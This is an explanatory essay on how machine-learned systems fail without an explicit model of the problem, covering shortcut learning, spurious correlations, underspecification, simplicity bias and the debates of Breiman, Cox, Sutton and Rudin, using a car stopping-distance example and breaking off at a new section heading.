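# How machine learning systems fail when they solve a problem without an explicit model of it

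## Two ways to build a system that solves a problem

In machine learning, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program's output matches a collection of examples, without anyone writing down how the problem works. Spam filters, speech recognition, many medical risk scores and the current kind of chatbot are made this way. In the older approach, still used for bridges, flight controls and tax software, a person first states how the problem works and then builds a system based on that description.

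Many people believe that the two ways fail differently. The usual criticism of machine learning is that a program fitted to examples can learn whatever was wrong with the examples, or solve them with a trick that fails elsewhere, and that nobody notices because there are no written assumptions to check. The usual praise for the older way is that its assumptions are written down, so other people can object to them. Both are claims about what happens in practice, so evidence can support or contradict them. Testing them requires some vocabulary, which is easiest to learn on a small problem.

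### How far a car travels before it stops

A driver going *v* metres per second sees an obstacle. For a reaction time *t* nothing happens, and the car covers *vt* metres. Then the brakes bite. The car has kinetic energy ½*mv*², and friction between tyres and road takes it away with a force of μ*mg*, where *m* is the car's mass, *g* the acceleration of gravity and μ (the coefficient of friction) a number for how well the tyres grip. Setting force times distance equal to the energy, the mass cancels and the braking distance is *v*²/(2μ*g*). The whole stopping distance is

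*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2μ*g*)

An explicit model is a stated account of how a problem works, in equations, causal relations or rules, that a person can read and check. An engineered system is one that someone designs from such a model, with the assumptions written in formulas, code or documents. For example, a car's stopping distance can be calculated as *d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2μ*g*), where *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the driver's reaction time, μ is the coefficient of friction with the road and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With *t* = 1 s and *g* = 9.8 m/s², a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs about 49 m to stop on a dry road (μ = 0.7) and about 71 m on a wet road (μ = 0.4).

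Suppose someone who knows no physics has a car and a test track. On a dry day she measures stopping distances of 17 m at 10 m/s and 49 m at 20 m/s, and draws a straight line through the two points: *d* = 3.19*v* − 14.6. This line is about the smallest possible learned system, meaning one whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to examples rather than from a written account of the problem. The line has two parameters and a large language model has billions, but both are fitted by the same basic procedure. Choosing the parameters is called training, and the loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Here the loss is the sum of squared gaps between the line and the measurements, Σ(*dᵢ* − *a* − *bvᵢ*)². A line can fit two points exactly, with zero loss, so a low training loss is little evidence on its own that the line is accurate at other speeds.

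So practitioners keep some examples back. Suppose she also made a run at 15 m/s and left it out of the fit. The line predicts 33 m, and the car took 31 m. The line passes this held-out test, which uses examples from the same source as the training data. It would also pass on any other dry-road run between 10 and 20 m/s, where the error never exceeds two metres.

| Speed and road | Formula | Fitted line |
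|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, dry | 17 m | 17 m |
| 15 m/s, dry | 31 m | 33 m |
| 20 m/s, dry | 49 m | 49 m |
| 40 m/s, dry | 157 m | 113 m |
| 20 m/s, wet | 71 m | 49 m |
| 40 m/s, wet | 244 m | 113 m |

The errors are in the lower half of the table. The training distribution is the range and mix of cases that the examples came from (dry road, moderate speed), and a distribution shift is a difference between it and the cases met in use. At 40 m/s, the straight line underestimates braking distance by 44 m because the actual distance grows with the square of speed rather than linearly.

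Fitting a curve of the form *av* + *bv*² to the same two dry runs easily fixes that error. The fitted curve is *v* + 0.0729*v*², which gives 157 m at 40 m/s, the same as the formula. But the curve is still wrong for the wet road, where it gives 49 m at 20 m/s, because 0.0729 is 1/(2μ*g*) with the dry road's value of μ. A reader could not tell this from the number alone.

The formula includes friction explicitly as μ, so people can argue about its value. Nave's *Stopping Distance for Auto* uses a nominal 0.8 for good tyres on a good surface, while Omni Calculator uses 0.7 for a dry road and 0.3 to 0.4 for a wet one. The American road-design manual of 1994 had designers use wet-road friction values that also cover surfaces near the end of their useful lives (AASHTO, 1994). People can also argue about the reaction time. The Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* lists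 a reaction distance of 42 m at 100 km/h, which implies a reaction time of about 1.5 seconds. Anyone who finds one second optimistic can use 1.5 seconds instead, which adds 10 m to the stopping distance at 20 m/s.

These advantages help only if somebody checks the formula's assumptions. A driver who leaves μ at 0.7 in the rain gets 49 m from the formula, the same wrong answer as from the line. The formula also makes an unstated assumption that the road is level. Braking-distance notes from the University of Idaho replace μ with *f* + *G*, friction plus the grade of the road, which raises the calculated braking distance at 20 m/s on a dry 5% downhill slope from 29 m to 31 m. The formula looks complete without the slope, so a reader has to know mechanics to notice that it is missing.

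### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and hidden bias

Suppose the track stays open in the rain, and for each run someone records the speed and whether the wipers are on. A model fitted to these records will predict a stopping distance about 22 m longer at 20 m/s when the wipers are on. Wipers don't affect stopping distance, but they tend to be on when the road is wet. A link that holds in the data at hand but not in general is a spurious correlation. It is a property of the data, and a system may or may not rely on it. A system that does will work on every run at the track but fail half an hour after a shower, when the wipers are off and the road is still wet, because it will predict 49 m for a car that needs 71 m. A decision rule that works on the training data and on standard tests but fails when conditions change is a shortcut.

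*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases, including image classifiers that did well on cows on grass but not on cows on a beach. In a toy example, the researchers trained a small neural network (a program made of layers of simple fitted units) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had been sorting by position.

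At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No held-out test from the same source can show which one a system learned. Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, could not have learned the position rule. Its designers had built in the assumption that position should not matter.

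Hidden data bias is a distortion in how people collected, labelled or selected the data, which a system reproduces even though no one stated it. For example, if a track closes whenever it rains, its records can all be accurate but still misleading as a collection, because they include no rainy days. A more serious example is the hiring tool that Amazon developed. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the company trained the tool on past human decisions, and it came to favour men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the names of women's colleges still indicated gender.

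### Learned does not mean unreadable

The two approaches overlap more than the car example suggests. The value of μ is fitted to measurements of tyres on asphalt, and most engineered systems contain many constants obtained in a similar way. Many learned systems are also easy to interpret. Logistic regression, a standard tool in medicine, multiplies each input by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, so a doctor can read the weights and object to one. Many products combine the two approaches. Weather forecasting, for example, has long used both physical equations and fitted corrections.

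Where a rule came from and whether people can read it are separate questions. COMPAS, for example, is a score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), experts designed the score using surveys with more than 130 items, and no standard learning algorithm produced it. Its documentation suggests that people could read it if its owner did not keep it secret.

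Her counterpart is a model from a learning algorithm called CORELS, and it fits in a sentence: predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida the two had similar error rates. The three-line version looks like a rule of thumb that a probation officer might have made up, but the computer found it by searching for the list of rules that minimises

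(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of complexity. At λ = 0.01 an additional rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place.

COMPAS is engineered but closed to inspection, while the rule list is learned and open. This complicates every kind of evidence, because when an unreadable learned system fails, the cause may be the learning, the unreadability, or both.

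### Breiman's two cultures

The debate over which way is better predates today's neural networks. Its most cited text is Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Breiman, a statistician, had returned to the university after thirteen years of consulting and disliked what he found there. He divided his profession into two cultures. The data modelling culture assumes a formula for how nature produces the data, then estimates the formula's parameters. The algorithmic modelling culture treats the mechanism as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well on a test set. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second.

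Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from an assumed formula are about the formula rather than nature. If the formula imitates nature badly, the conclusions may be wrong, and the usual checks won't reveal it. When he simulated data in seven dimensions with a controlled amount of curvature, the standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. He proposed instead checking how closely a model predicts cases that were not used to fit it.

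One of his demonstrations used records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Guessing that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression reduced the error rate to 17.4%, and random forests, his method of letting many randomised decision trees vote, reduced it to 12.3%. The forest also singled out two variables as important that the regression had not ranked at the top. A regression using only one of these two variables did better than the regression using all nineteen.

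The comparison is a good demonstration of his point that a readable model can be a poor guide to its subject, but it is small. The gap between the two methods is about eight patients. Every test patient also came from the same data set as the training patients, so the comparison doesn't show how either method would perform at another hospital.

Breiman acknowledged a difficulty with his own approach, which he named after the film *Rashomon*. Many different models can have about the same error. Choosing five predictors out of thirty gives about 140,000 candidate equations, and many of them come within 1% of the lowest error but differ in which variables they treat as important. He also trained one small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He saw this as a problem for interpretation and suggested averaging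 over many models as one possible fix. Systems with equal scores on the held-out test can also behave differently elsewhere, a problem later named underspecification.

Breiman's target was also narrower than his title suggests. He mostly attacked models that statisticians had picked for convenience, such as a linear regression of professors' salaries on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. Such a model is readable, but it isn't a theory of how universities set pay. In his reply to critics, he accepted that a data model is appropriate when the mechanism is understood well enough to determine the model's form, as with the stopping-distance formula. Twenty years later, in the retrospect *The Two Cultures*, Kass still objected that Breiman had held statistical models to an impossible standard by expecting them to represent established mechanisms, and had ignored how good statisticians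 actually work.

The journal printed replies along with the paper, including one from David Cox. Cox granted, against his own inclinations, that a purely empirical black box is sometimes best when the cases to be predicted closely resemble the data, and he suggested short-term economic forecasts and real-time flood forecasts as examples. But often the prediction is "under quite different conditions from the data", as when predicting the course of an epidemic or how cancer rates would change if doctors cut the use of X-rays by a tenth. He thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

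Breiman quoted the passage in his rejoinder and agreed with it. His disagreement with Cox was over how much of the world's prediction work involves distribution shift. Breiman, thinking of speech, handwriting and gene data, believed that most of the interesting problems did not involve it. Cox also suspected that weak data and weak study design limit conclusions more often than the analysis does, which would be a problem for both cultures.

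Bradley Efron's objections were more practical. He warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning them, and that complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones. He added that the post office may be satisfied with any program that reads addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys are meant to identify causes. Breiman answered that the better a model predicted, the more he would trust the causal factors it identified. He also pointed to physics, where Einstein's equations replaced Newton's simpler ones and nobody asked to go back to Newton's. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because general relativity is hard but written down, so a physicist can say what it assumes, while a forest of a hundred trees has no written statement of its assumptions.

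Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, sided with Breiman but gave reason to doubt that one must choose between the two approaches. His firm had been fitting scorecards to customer data since the 1960s, claiming only that the formula worked on the test sample, not that it was true. But clients, lawyers and regulators had to be able to understand the scorecards, and the engineers made certain scores fall as missed payments rose, regardless of the pattern in the data.

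Hoadley also had three extra test samples, taken one, two and three years after the original, which is rare. They allowed external validation, a test on data from a different place, time or institution. A large scorecard with 162 fitted weights beat the firm's usual smaller ones on all four samples. This is evidence against the view that simpler models must last longer. Hoadley still thought that a high test score does not guarantee high performance later, and his company rebuilt some of its core products every 18 to 24 months.

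### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which a program improves by trial and reward), argued for learning more bluntly than Breiman had. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay, describes a pattern that recurred several times in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a domain into a program, which always helps at first. Then progress stalls, computation gets cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it outperforms theirs by a wide margin.

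He draws on four cases. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, and search combined with learning from self-play did the same in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features. He concludes that designers should build in methods for discovering structure rather than the structure people have already discovered.

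Sutton's history of which methods scored highest is hard to dispute, but it applies only partly here. Chess and Go come with complete written rules, and search programs run on those rules, so the winning programs dropped human advice about strategy but kept the explicit model of the game. Sutton also notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, which are assumptions about images. The essay is about performance and doesn't cover whether the winning systems fail without warning when conditions change, so a reader could accept all of it and still worry about shortcuts.

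### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Rudin agrees with Breiman that test-set accuracy matters, but rejects his conclusion that simple, readable functions do not make the most accurate predictors. She calls it a myth that more readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns each represent something, such as age or number of arrests. She reports that on a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and in its own assumptions, and repeating the process. On this account, readability helps improve accuracy, but a study that runs several algorithms once on the same fixed data set will not show that benefit.

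She is just as critical of the common compromise of keeping the black box and adding a second program to explain it. If the explanation always matched the black box, it could replace the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and nobody knows which cases those are.

She proposes a rule against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position and explains why the stakes matter. Machine learning developed through work on handwriting recognition and online advertising, where an occasional error does little harm, and practitioners then brought the same habits to decisions where even one error may be unacceptable.

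Rudin concedes that readable models take more computation, expertise and analyst time. She also concedes that images are a harder case, because deep learning has brought major gains there and it is less clear what readability would mean. She has never met a high-stakes task that required a black box, but her evidence comes mostly from problems she has worked on herself, in fields where the data are usually in tables.

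### What each of them would expect the evidence to show

On Breiman's view, learned systems should do better wherever the mechanism is complicated and the test resembles the training data, and readable models that nobody has checked against fresh cases should be wrong fairly often. Cox would expect the learned systems' lead to shrink or reverse as conditions move away from the data, because an explicit model of the process can supply information that the examples lack. He would also expect bad data to damage both kinds of system. Efron warns against trusting comparisons in which the inventors of the new method also set up the old one.

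Sutton did not address brittleness, but his lesson suggests that more data and computation will gradually remove it. Geirhos and colleagues disagree. They argue that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when a data set grows by some orders of magnitude, and that data cannot replace making assumptions. Testing whether larger systems still take shortcuts would help decide between the two views. In medicine, at least, the problem was far from solved when Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*. They listed distribution shift and spurious correlations among its severe challenges, and domain knowledge and transparent models among the promising remedies.

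Rudin's position implies the riskiest prediction. If faults survive because systems are opaque, then audits of black boxes should keep finding errors that people would have caught at once if they could have read the model. In systems with readable assumptions, people should find errors early, before they do harm. A readable system that failed badly because of a faulty assumption that had been in its documents all along would be evidence against her position.

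## Why fitting data alone leaves room for shortcuts

Cox doubted predictions about conditions unlike those in the data, and Geirhos and colleagues argued that data cannot replace assumptions. Both positions depend on what the training procedure rewards, and the procedure is simple enough that we can trace a shortcut through it with basic arithmetic.

### What training rewards

Suppose there are *n* training examples, each with an input *xᵢ* and a correct answer *yᵢ*. The learner searches a family of possible predictors *f* for the one with the lowest average loss:

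*R*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*yᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ*))

*L* is the loss on one example, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average *R* is the empirical risk, and choosing the *f* that minimises it is called empirical risk minimisation. This procedure produced the straight line through the braking measurements, with the squared gap as *L*. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the standard workflow, in which developers also use the held-out score to choose between designs and settings.

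Both steps only compare predictions with labels in data from one source, so two predictors that give the same answers have the same risk, whatever features they use. Using a feature that improves prediction in the training distribution lowers the risk, whether or not that feature will still predict the label next year or in another town.

### Two features that disagree

Take a yes-or-no question with equally many cases of each kind, and two features that each point to yes or no. The intended feature, the one the developer has in mind, matches the right answer 80% of the time. The shortcut matches it 95% of the time. Assume also that the two are independent given the label, so that among cases with the same true answer, an error by one feature is no clue to an error by the other. A hundred typical cases then look like this:

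| | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature right | 76 | 4 |
| Intended feature wrong | 19 | 1 |

The features agree in 77 of 100 cases. In the other 23, the shortcut is right 19 times, so following it every time gives the fewest errors.

Logistic regression reaches the same result by adding log-odds. The intended feature contributes ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4 = 1.39 for or against "yes", and the shortcut contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94. When they conflict, the sum favors the shortcut's answer by about 1.6. So the best possible classifier with access to both features makes the same decisions as one that uses only the shortcut.

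That classifier scores 95% both in training and on a held-out test, but only 50% on data where the shortcut is no better than a coin flip. The intended feature alone would still give 80% there, but its weight is too small to change any prediction.

The classifier is also overconfident in the new place. When the features agree, it assigns its answer a probability of 98.7% but is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, it assigns 83% and is right 20% of the time. A user who kept only the most confident answers would do no better than by using the intended feature alone.

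### More of the same data

The estimate of the shortcut's hit rate has a standard error of about two percentage points with 100 examples and about 0.2 with 10,000. Both estimates centre on 95%, so more examples from the same source only strengthen the preference for the shortcut.

A shortcut differs from an overfitted rule, which matches peculiarities of the training examples. An overfitted rule fails on other examples from the same source, so a held-out test exposes it. The classifier above has two weights, could be trained on a million examples, and does equally well on training and held-out examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a series of filters in which the held-out test removes overfitted rules, but shortcuts remain until the next stage, when conditions change.

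Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, although rats see colour badly. The rats were smelling the paint on the walls, and the apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. This account comes from a colleague's recollection, not a published experiment. Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts in neural networks partly to the task. A classifier needs only features that separate the categories in its data, so it doesn't have to represent what a typical cat looks like. Standard networks therefore classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant.

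A larger sample can help if the original sample was distorted. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that come from sampling from those that exist in the world. If one photographer took all the pictures of waterbirds and signed them, the signature predicts the label, and collecting pictures more widely removes the link. However, waterbirds spend more time on water, so even a fair sample would contain the correlation between waterbirds and water.

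### When several rules tie

In the example with two features, a learner needed the shortcut to get the best training score. Many tasks don't require a shortcut. A clear photograph of a bird contains enough information to identify the bird without the background, so a good rule and a bad one may reach the same score, which then gives no basis for choosing between them. This is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) measured how much it matters in practice.

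Researchers trained the same system several times on the same data, changing little except the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They checked that the resulting versions scored similarly on the held-out test, then ran stress tests on them, each designed to probe one particular behaviour.

One experiment trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed. Their held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7%, perhaps because pixelated pictures are harder to classify, but the standard deviation also rose to 2.4 points. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated photographs.

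A larger classifier, pretrained on many more images, did far better on average, scoring 86.2% on the ordinary test and 55.5% on the pixelated one. But how well each copy did still depended on luck. The copies' scores varied by 1.9 points on pictures with reduced contrast, about twenty times as much as on the ordinary test.

Another experiment used BERT, a language model, to score how similar two sentences are. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times with different random seeds and adapted each version to the task 20 times. The resulting 100 systems gave scores that correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. For many professions, the researchers then compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking", and checked how closely the difference in similarity followed the share of women in that profession in American employment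 statistics. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and had little relation to the systems' accuracy. So a system could do the task accurately without a strong gender stereotype. The seed changed how much each system relied on gender, but even the lowest correlation was well above zero.

Training many copies and keeping one that passes a stress test is unreliable, because passing one test can be a poor guide to passing another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) used two test sets to measure copies' proven resistance to small changes in the input. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for a data set called Mars Frost. Variation between copies also weakens comparisons between methods, as *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025)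 argues for medical imaging. If two runs of one system can differ significantly, a small lead over a rival system is weak evidence that the leading system is better.

### Readable models tie as well

D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in simple formulas. They built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure in the eye from genetic variants. Many variants fall into clusters that nearly always occur together, and the models differed only in which variant they used from each cluster. All did about equally well on British participants in a large health database. On participants whom the researchers classed as non-British, their scores varied much more, and the models' scores on the two groups had a rank correlation of only 0.135. The weights of such a model are easy to read, but a reader can't tell from a weight on one variant whether that variant matters or its neighbour does.

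Even a textbook theory can have this problem. The standard equations for an epidemic have a transmission rate β and an average infectious period *D*. At the start, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. It is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 per day and *D* = 10 days, and when β = 0.7 per day and *D* = 2 days. In both cases, infections initially double every three and a half days, but 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and 4.5% with the second.

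With an explicit epidemic model, people can use other evidence to narrow down the parameters that the early curve leaves ambiguous. *D* is the time that a patient stays infectious, so doctors can measure it in patients, and surveys of social contacts provide information about β. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemic models used for policy draw on this kind of evidence. A neural network fitted to the early curve would have the same ambiguity in its weights, but nobody could measure those weights in patients. This seems a better argument for explicit models than readability alone, because people can use what they read in the model to find more evidence.

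### No learning without assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorem describes the general problem. Suppose two switches control a lamp in some unknown way. There are four switch positions and sixteen possible wirings. Trying three positions leaves two possible wirings, which differ only in what happens at the fourth. Any guess about that position is right for one wiring and wrong for the other, so every method of guessing scores 50% on positions it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible wirings. David Wolpert proved the result for supervised learning in general in 1996. The expected error rises with the number of possible answers. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives it as (*k* − 1)/*k* for *k* answers, or 90% for ten.

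Learners beat chance on real tasks because real tasks aren't a random draw from all possible ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are mostly simple, meaning a short program could reproduce their patterns, and that neural networks are biased towards such patterns. They rearranged tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and networks designed for photographs could still learn from them, with provable limits on the error. Even untrained language models, with random weights, were biased towards simple number sequences.

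Goldblum and colleagues conclude, in line with Sutton's view, that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many problems without special assumptions for each. But their argument assumes that the unseen cases come from the same source as the seen ones, and they treat failures under changed conditions as a separate matter. A preference for simple rules explains why a network can do well on the held-out test at all, but it also favours rules based on the background over rules based on the bird whenever the background rules are simpler.

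### The pull of the simple rule

Simplicity bias can steer a learner towards a shortcut even when the intended feature is perfect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with two inputs. The core feature always matches the label and has strength β_c. The spurious one matches it with probability α and has strength β_s, where strength is simply the size of the numbers that the model receives. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Starting from zero, the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That product is β_c for the core feature and β_s(2α − 1) for the spurious one, so the spurious feature gets ahead if

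β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

At α = 0.95 this happens once the spurious feature is about 1.11 times as strong as the core one. In the paper's experiments, what the model learned changed at this boundary. With enough training steps, a linear model like this would still settle on the feature that is never wrong, but a developer who stops training early gets a model that relies on the shortcut. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which deeper networks preferred features that a straight-line rule can use, even when features that need a curved rule predicted better.

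How much data there is also matters, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate the effect. They treat learning as writing the shortest complete description of the labels, which has the length

(bits to describe the rule) + *N* × (bits per example to correct the rule's errors)

for *N* examples. Suppose, reversing the earlier numbers, that the shortcut is right 80% of the time and the intended rule 95%. Correcting errors then costs 0.72 bits per example for the shortcut and 0.29 for the intended rule. If the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the cheaper choice after about 2,300 examples. More data cures the shortcut in this case. With the original numbers, where the shortcut is the better predictor, a more complicated intended rule never catches up.

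Marty and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits with planted colours and watermarks. The amounts of data at which networks switched from one feature to another correlated at 0.976 with the predicted amounts. The features in these artificial pictures separate more cleanly than those in real photographs, so the formula may be less accurate on real photographs. Still, the formula suggests a way to settle part of the disagreement between Sutton and Geirhos. Scale should remove shortcuts that are easy to learn but only moderately predictive, and leave those that predict better than the intended feature.

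Which rule counts as simple also depends on the learner. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to accept or reject strings of brackets. A network could classify every training string correctly either by checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. When given strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting, one group accepted nearly all of them and another rejected most. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, and those with two layers learned it more often than those with three. A penalty on large weights, usually expected to favour simple rules, made two-layer networks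 more likely to learn nesting and the others more likely to learn counting.

Other design choices change the preference too. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) steered networks towards either half of a two-part picture by changing the activation function, the small formula that each unit applies to its input. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that learns several features at once, on images of digits with a misleading pixel added. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent did better because it favours the dominant feature, which was then the digit. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. The bias towards simplicity is therefore adjustable, and it protects against shortcuts about as readily as it causes them, depending on which feature is dominant.

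### Seeing and doing

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on the mathematics of cause and effect, gives a further reason why data may not be enough. He distinguishes P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of *Y* when one sees *X*, from P(*Y* | do(*X*)), the probability of *Y* when someone sets *X*. For example, a car with its wipers on is more likely to have a long stopping distance because it is probably raining, but switching the wipers on doesn't make a long stopping distance more likely.

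Suppose records show that *X* and *Y*, each either 0 or 1 and each value equally common, agree in 80% of cases. *X* might cause *Y*, or *Y* might cause *X*. Both mechanisms can produce the same records, so even a billion rows would not distinguish them. If someone then sets *X* to 1 in every case, *Y* will be 1 in 80% of cases if *X* is the cause, but will remain 1 in only 50% if *Y* is the cause. A learner fitted only to the records cannot predict which will happen. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), the same holds for language models, because training on the next word gives the same signal whether a model has learned an association or the effect of an action.

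People who write explicit models cannot read the direction of causation from such a table either. They assume it or run an experiment, and a written model at least shows which direction they chose. Most learned systems train on a fixed snapshot of the world, as Bell and Wang (2026) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, so they usually have no experiments to learn from. Researchers disagree about how much causal structure anyone could extract from such a snapshot.

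Prediction often doesn't require a causal link, though. Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range, which predicts how bright the night will be because the phase of the moon drives both. The link isn't causal, but it is stable enough that a forecaster could use it for centuries. Few of the 65 machine learning papers they examined defined a spurious correlation in causal terms. Researchers instead tended to ask whether a feature was relevant to the task, would generalise, was one that a human would use, or might do harm. The answers depend on the purpose of the task, which can't be determined from an image's pixels and label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes that if the task is to sort birds by habitat, the water in the picture is the intended feature and the bird's own features are spurious.

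### How to get rid of a shortcut

Some learners may still avoid shortcuts, and changing the data can remove one. In the earlier example, the intended feature was right 80% of the time and the shortcut 95%. If half of the examples now come from a second place, where the shortcut is right only half the time, its overall accuracy drops to 72.5% and its log-odds fall to 0.97, below the intended feature's 1.39. The best classifier then follows the intended feature whenever the two disagree, and scores 80% in both places. Slightly more than a third of the examples coming from the second place would be enough. Nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance, but somebody has to collect data where it fails. Teney and colleagues list data from several environments, edited counterexamples and data that change over time as suitable for this purpose.

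This remedy stops working if the classifier can tell the two locations apart. It can then use the shortcut in the first location, with 95% accuracy, and the intended feature in the second, with 80%. The average of 87.5% is higher than the 80% it would get by using the intended feature in both, so training favours this arrangement, which will fail in a third location that resembles the first. In the experiments by Marty and colleagues, the watermarks let the networks recognise the source of a picture in this way. The networks relied on the digit when trained on moderate amounts of data, but with more data they memorised the watermarks and switched to them, which made them less robust.

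Developers can also restrict what a system may use. D'Amour and colleagues examined a system that predicts kidney injury from hospital records and found that its predictions depended partly on the time of day. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the timestamp did just as well on held-out data. A restriction like this doesn't lower held-out accuracy when good and bad rules score equally well. With the 80% and 95% features, it would lower held-out accuracy by fifteen points, which is hard to justify to anyone who judges systems by that measure. The restriction is also an assumption that people can dispute, since kidney function does vary somewhat over the day.

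Teney and colleagues tried to reduce the guesswork by training several models at once and forcing each to rely on different features. This can reveal a good rule that ordinary training misses, but someone still has to select it using expert knowledge or data from elsewhere. Held-out accuracy is not enough to select it without further assumptions, and the right assumption depends on the task. For example, it is sensible to prefer shape for birds and colour for traffic signs.

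### Whether opacity is to blame

All the decisive information in these examples comes from outside the training data. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to capture. She considered this a bigger obstacle than people's inability to read a neural network. The classifier with two features supports her, because anyone can inspect its weights, 1.39 and 2.94, but no one can tell from them which feature will fail elsewhere.

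Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that her claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that explaining a phenomenon with the help of a network requires understanding the network as well. The bracket experiments give a more practical reason to inspect a network. Li and colleagues examined which brackets each network gave weight to on ordinary strings, and could usually predict from this which networks would apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. These were tiny networks on an artificial task, and some of the components that predicted use of the rule actually worked against it. Still, inspection provided evidence about behaviour under changed conditions that held-out accuracy could not.

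## Experiments where the true law is known

Li and colleagues could tell which of their networks had learned nesting because they had written the rule that generated the strings. Other researchers do the same with richer problems. They simulate data from an explicit model, such as Newton's law of gravity, and train a network on the data alone. Since they know the correct law, they can check whether the network found it or found something else that predicts equally well. Researchers can't make this comparison for a network trained on hospital records, because nobody knows the exact laws that produced those records.

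Researchers usually ask whether the network has a world model, meaning an internal representation of the states and laws that generate the data, rather than a set of rules of thumb. Planetary motion is a natural test. In the seventeenth century Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton's law explained the ellipses and also let people calculate things they could not get from Kepler's geometry, such as the strength of the pull on a planet.

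### A network trained on orbits

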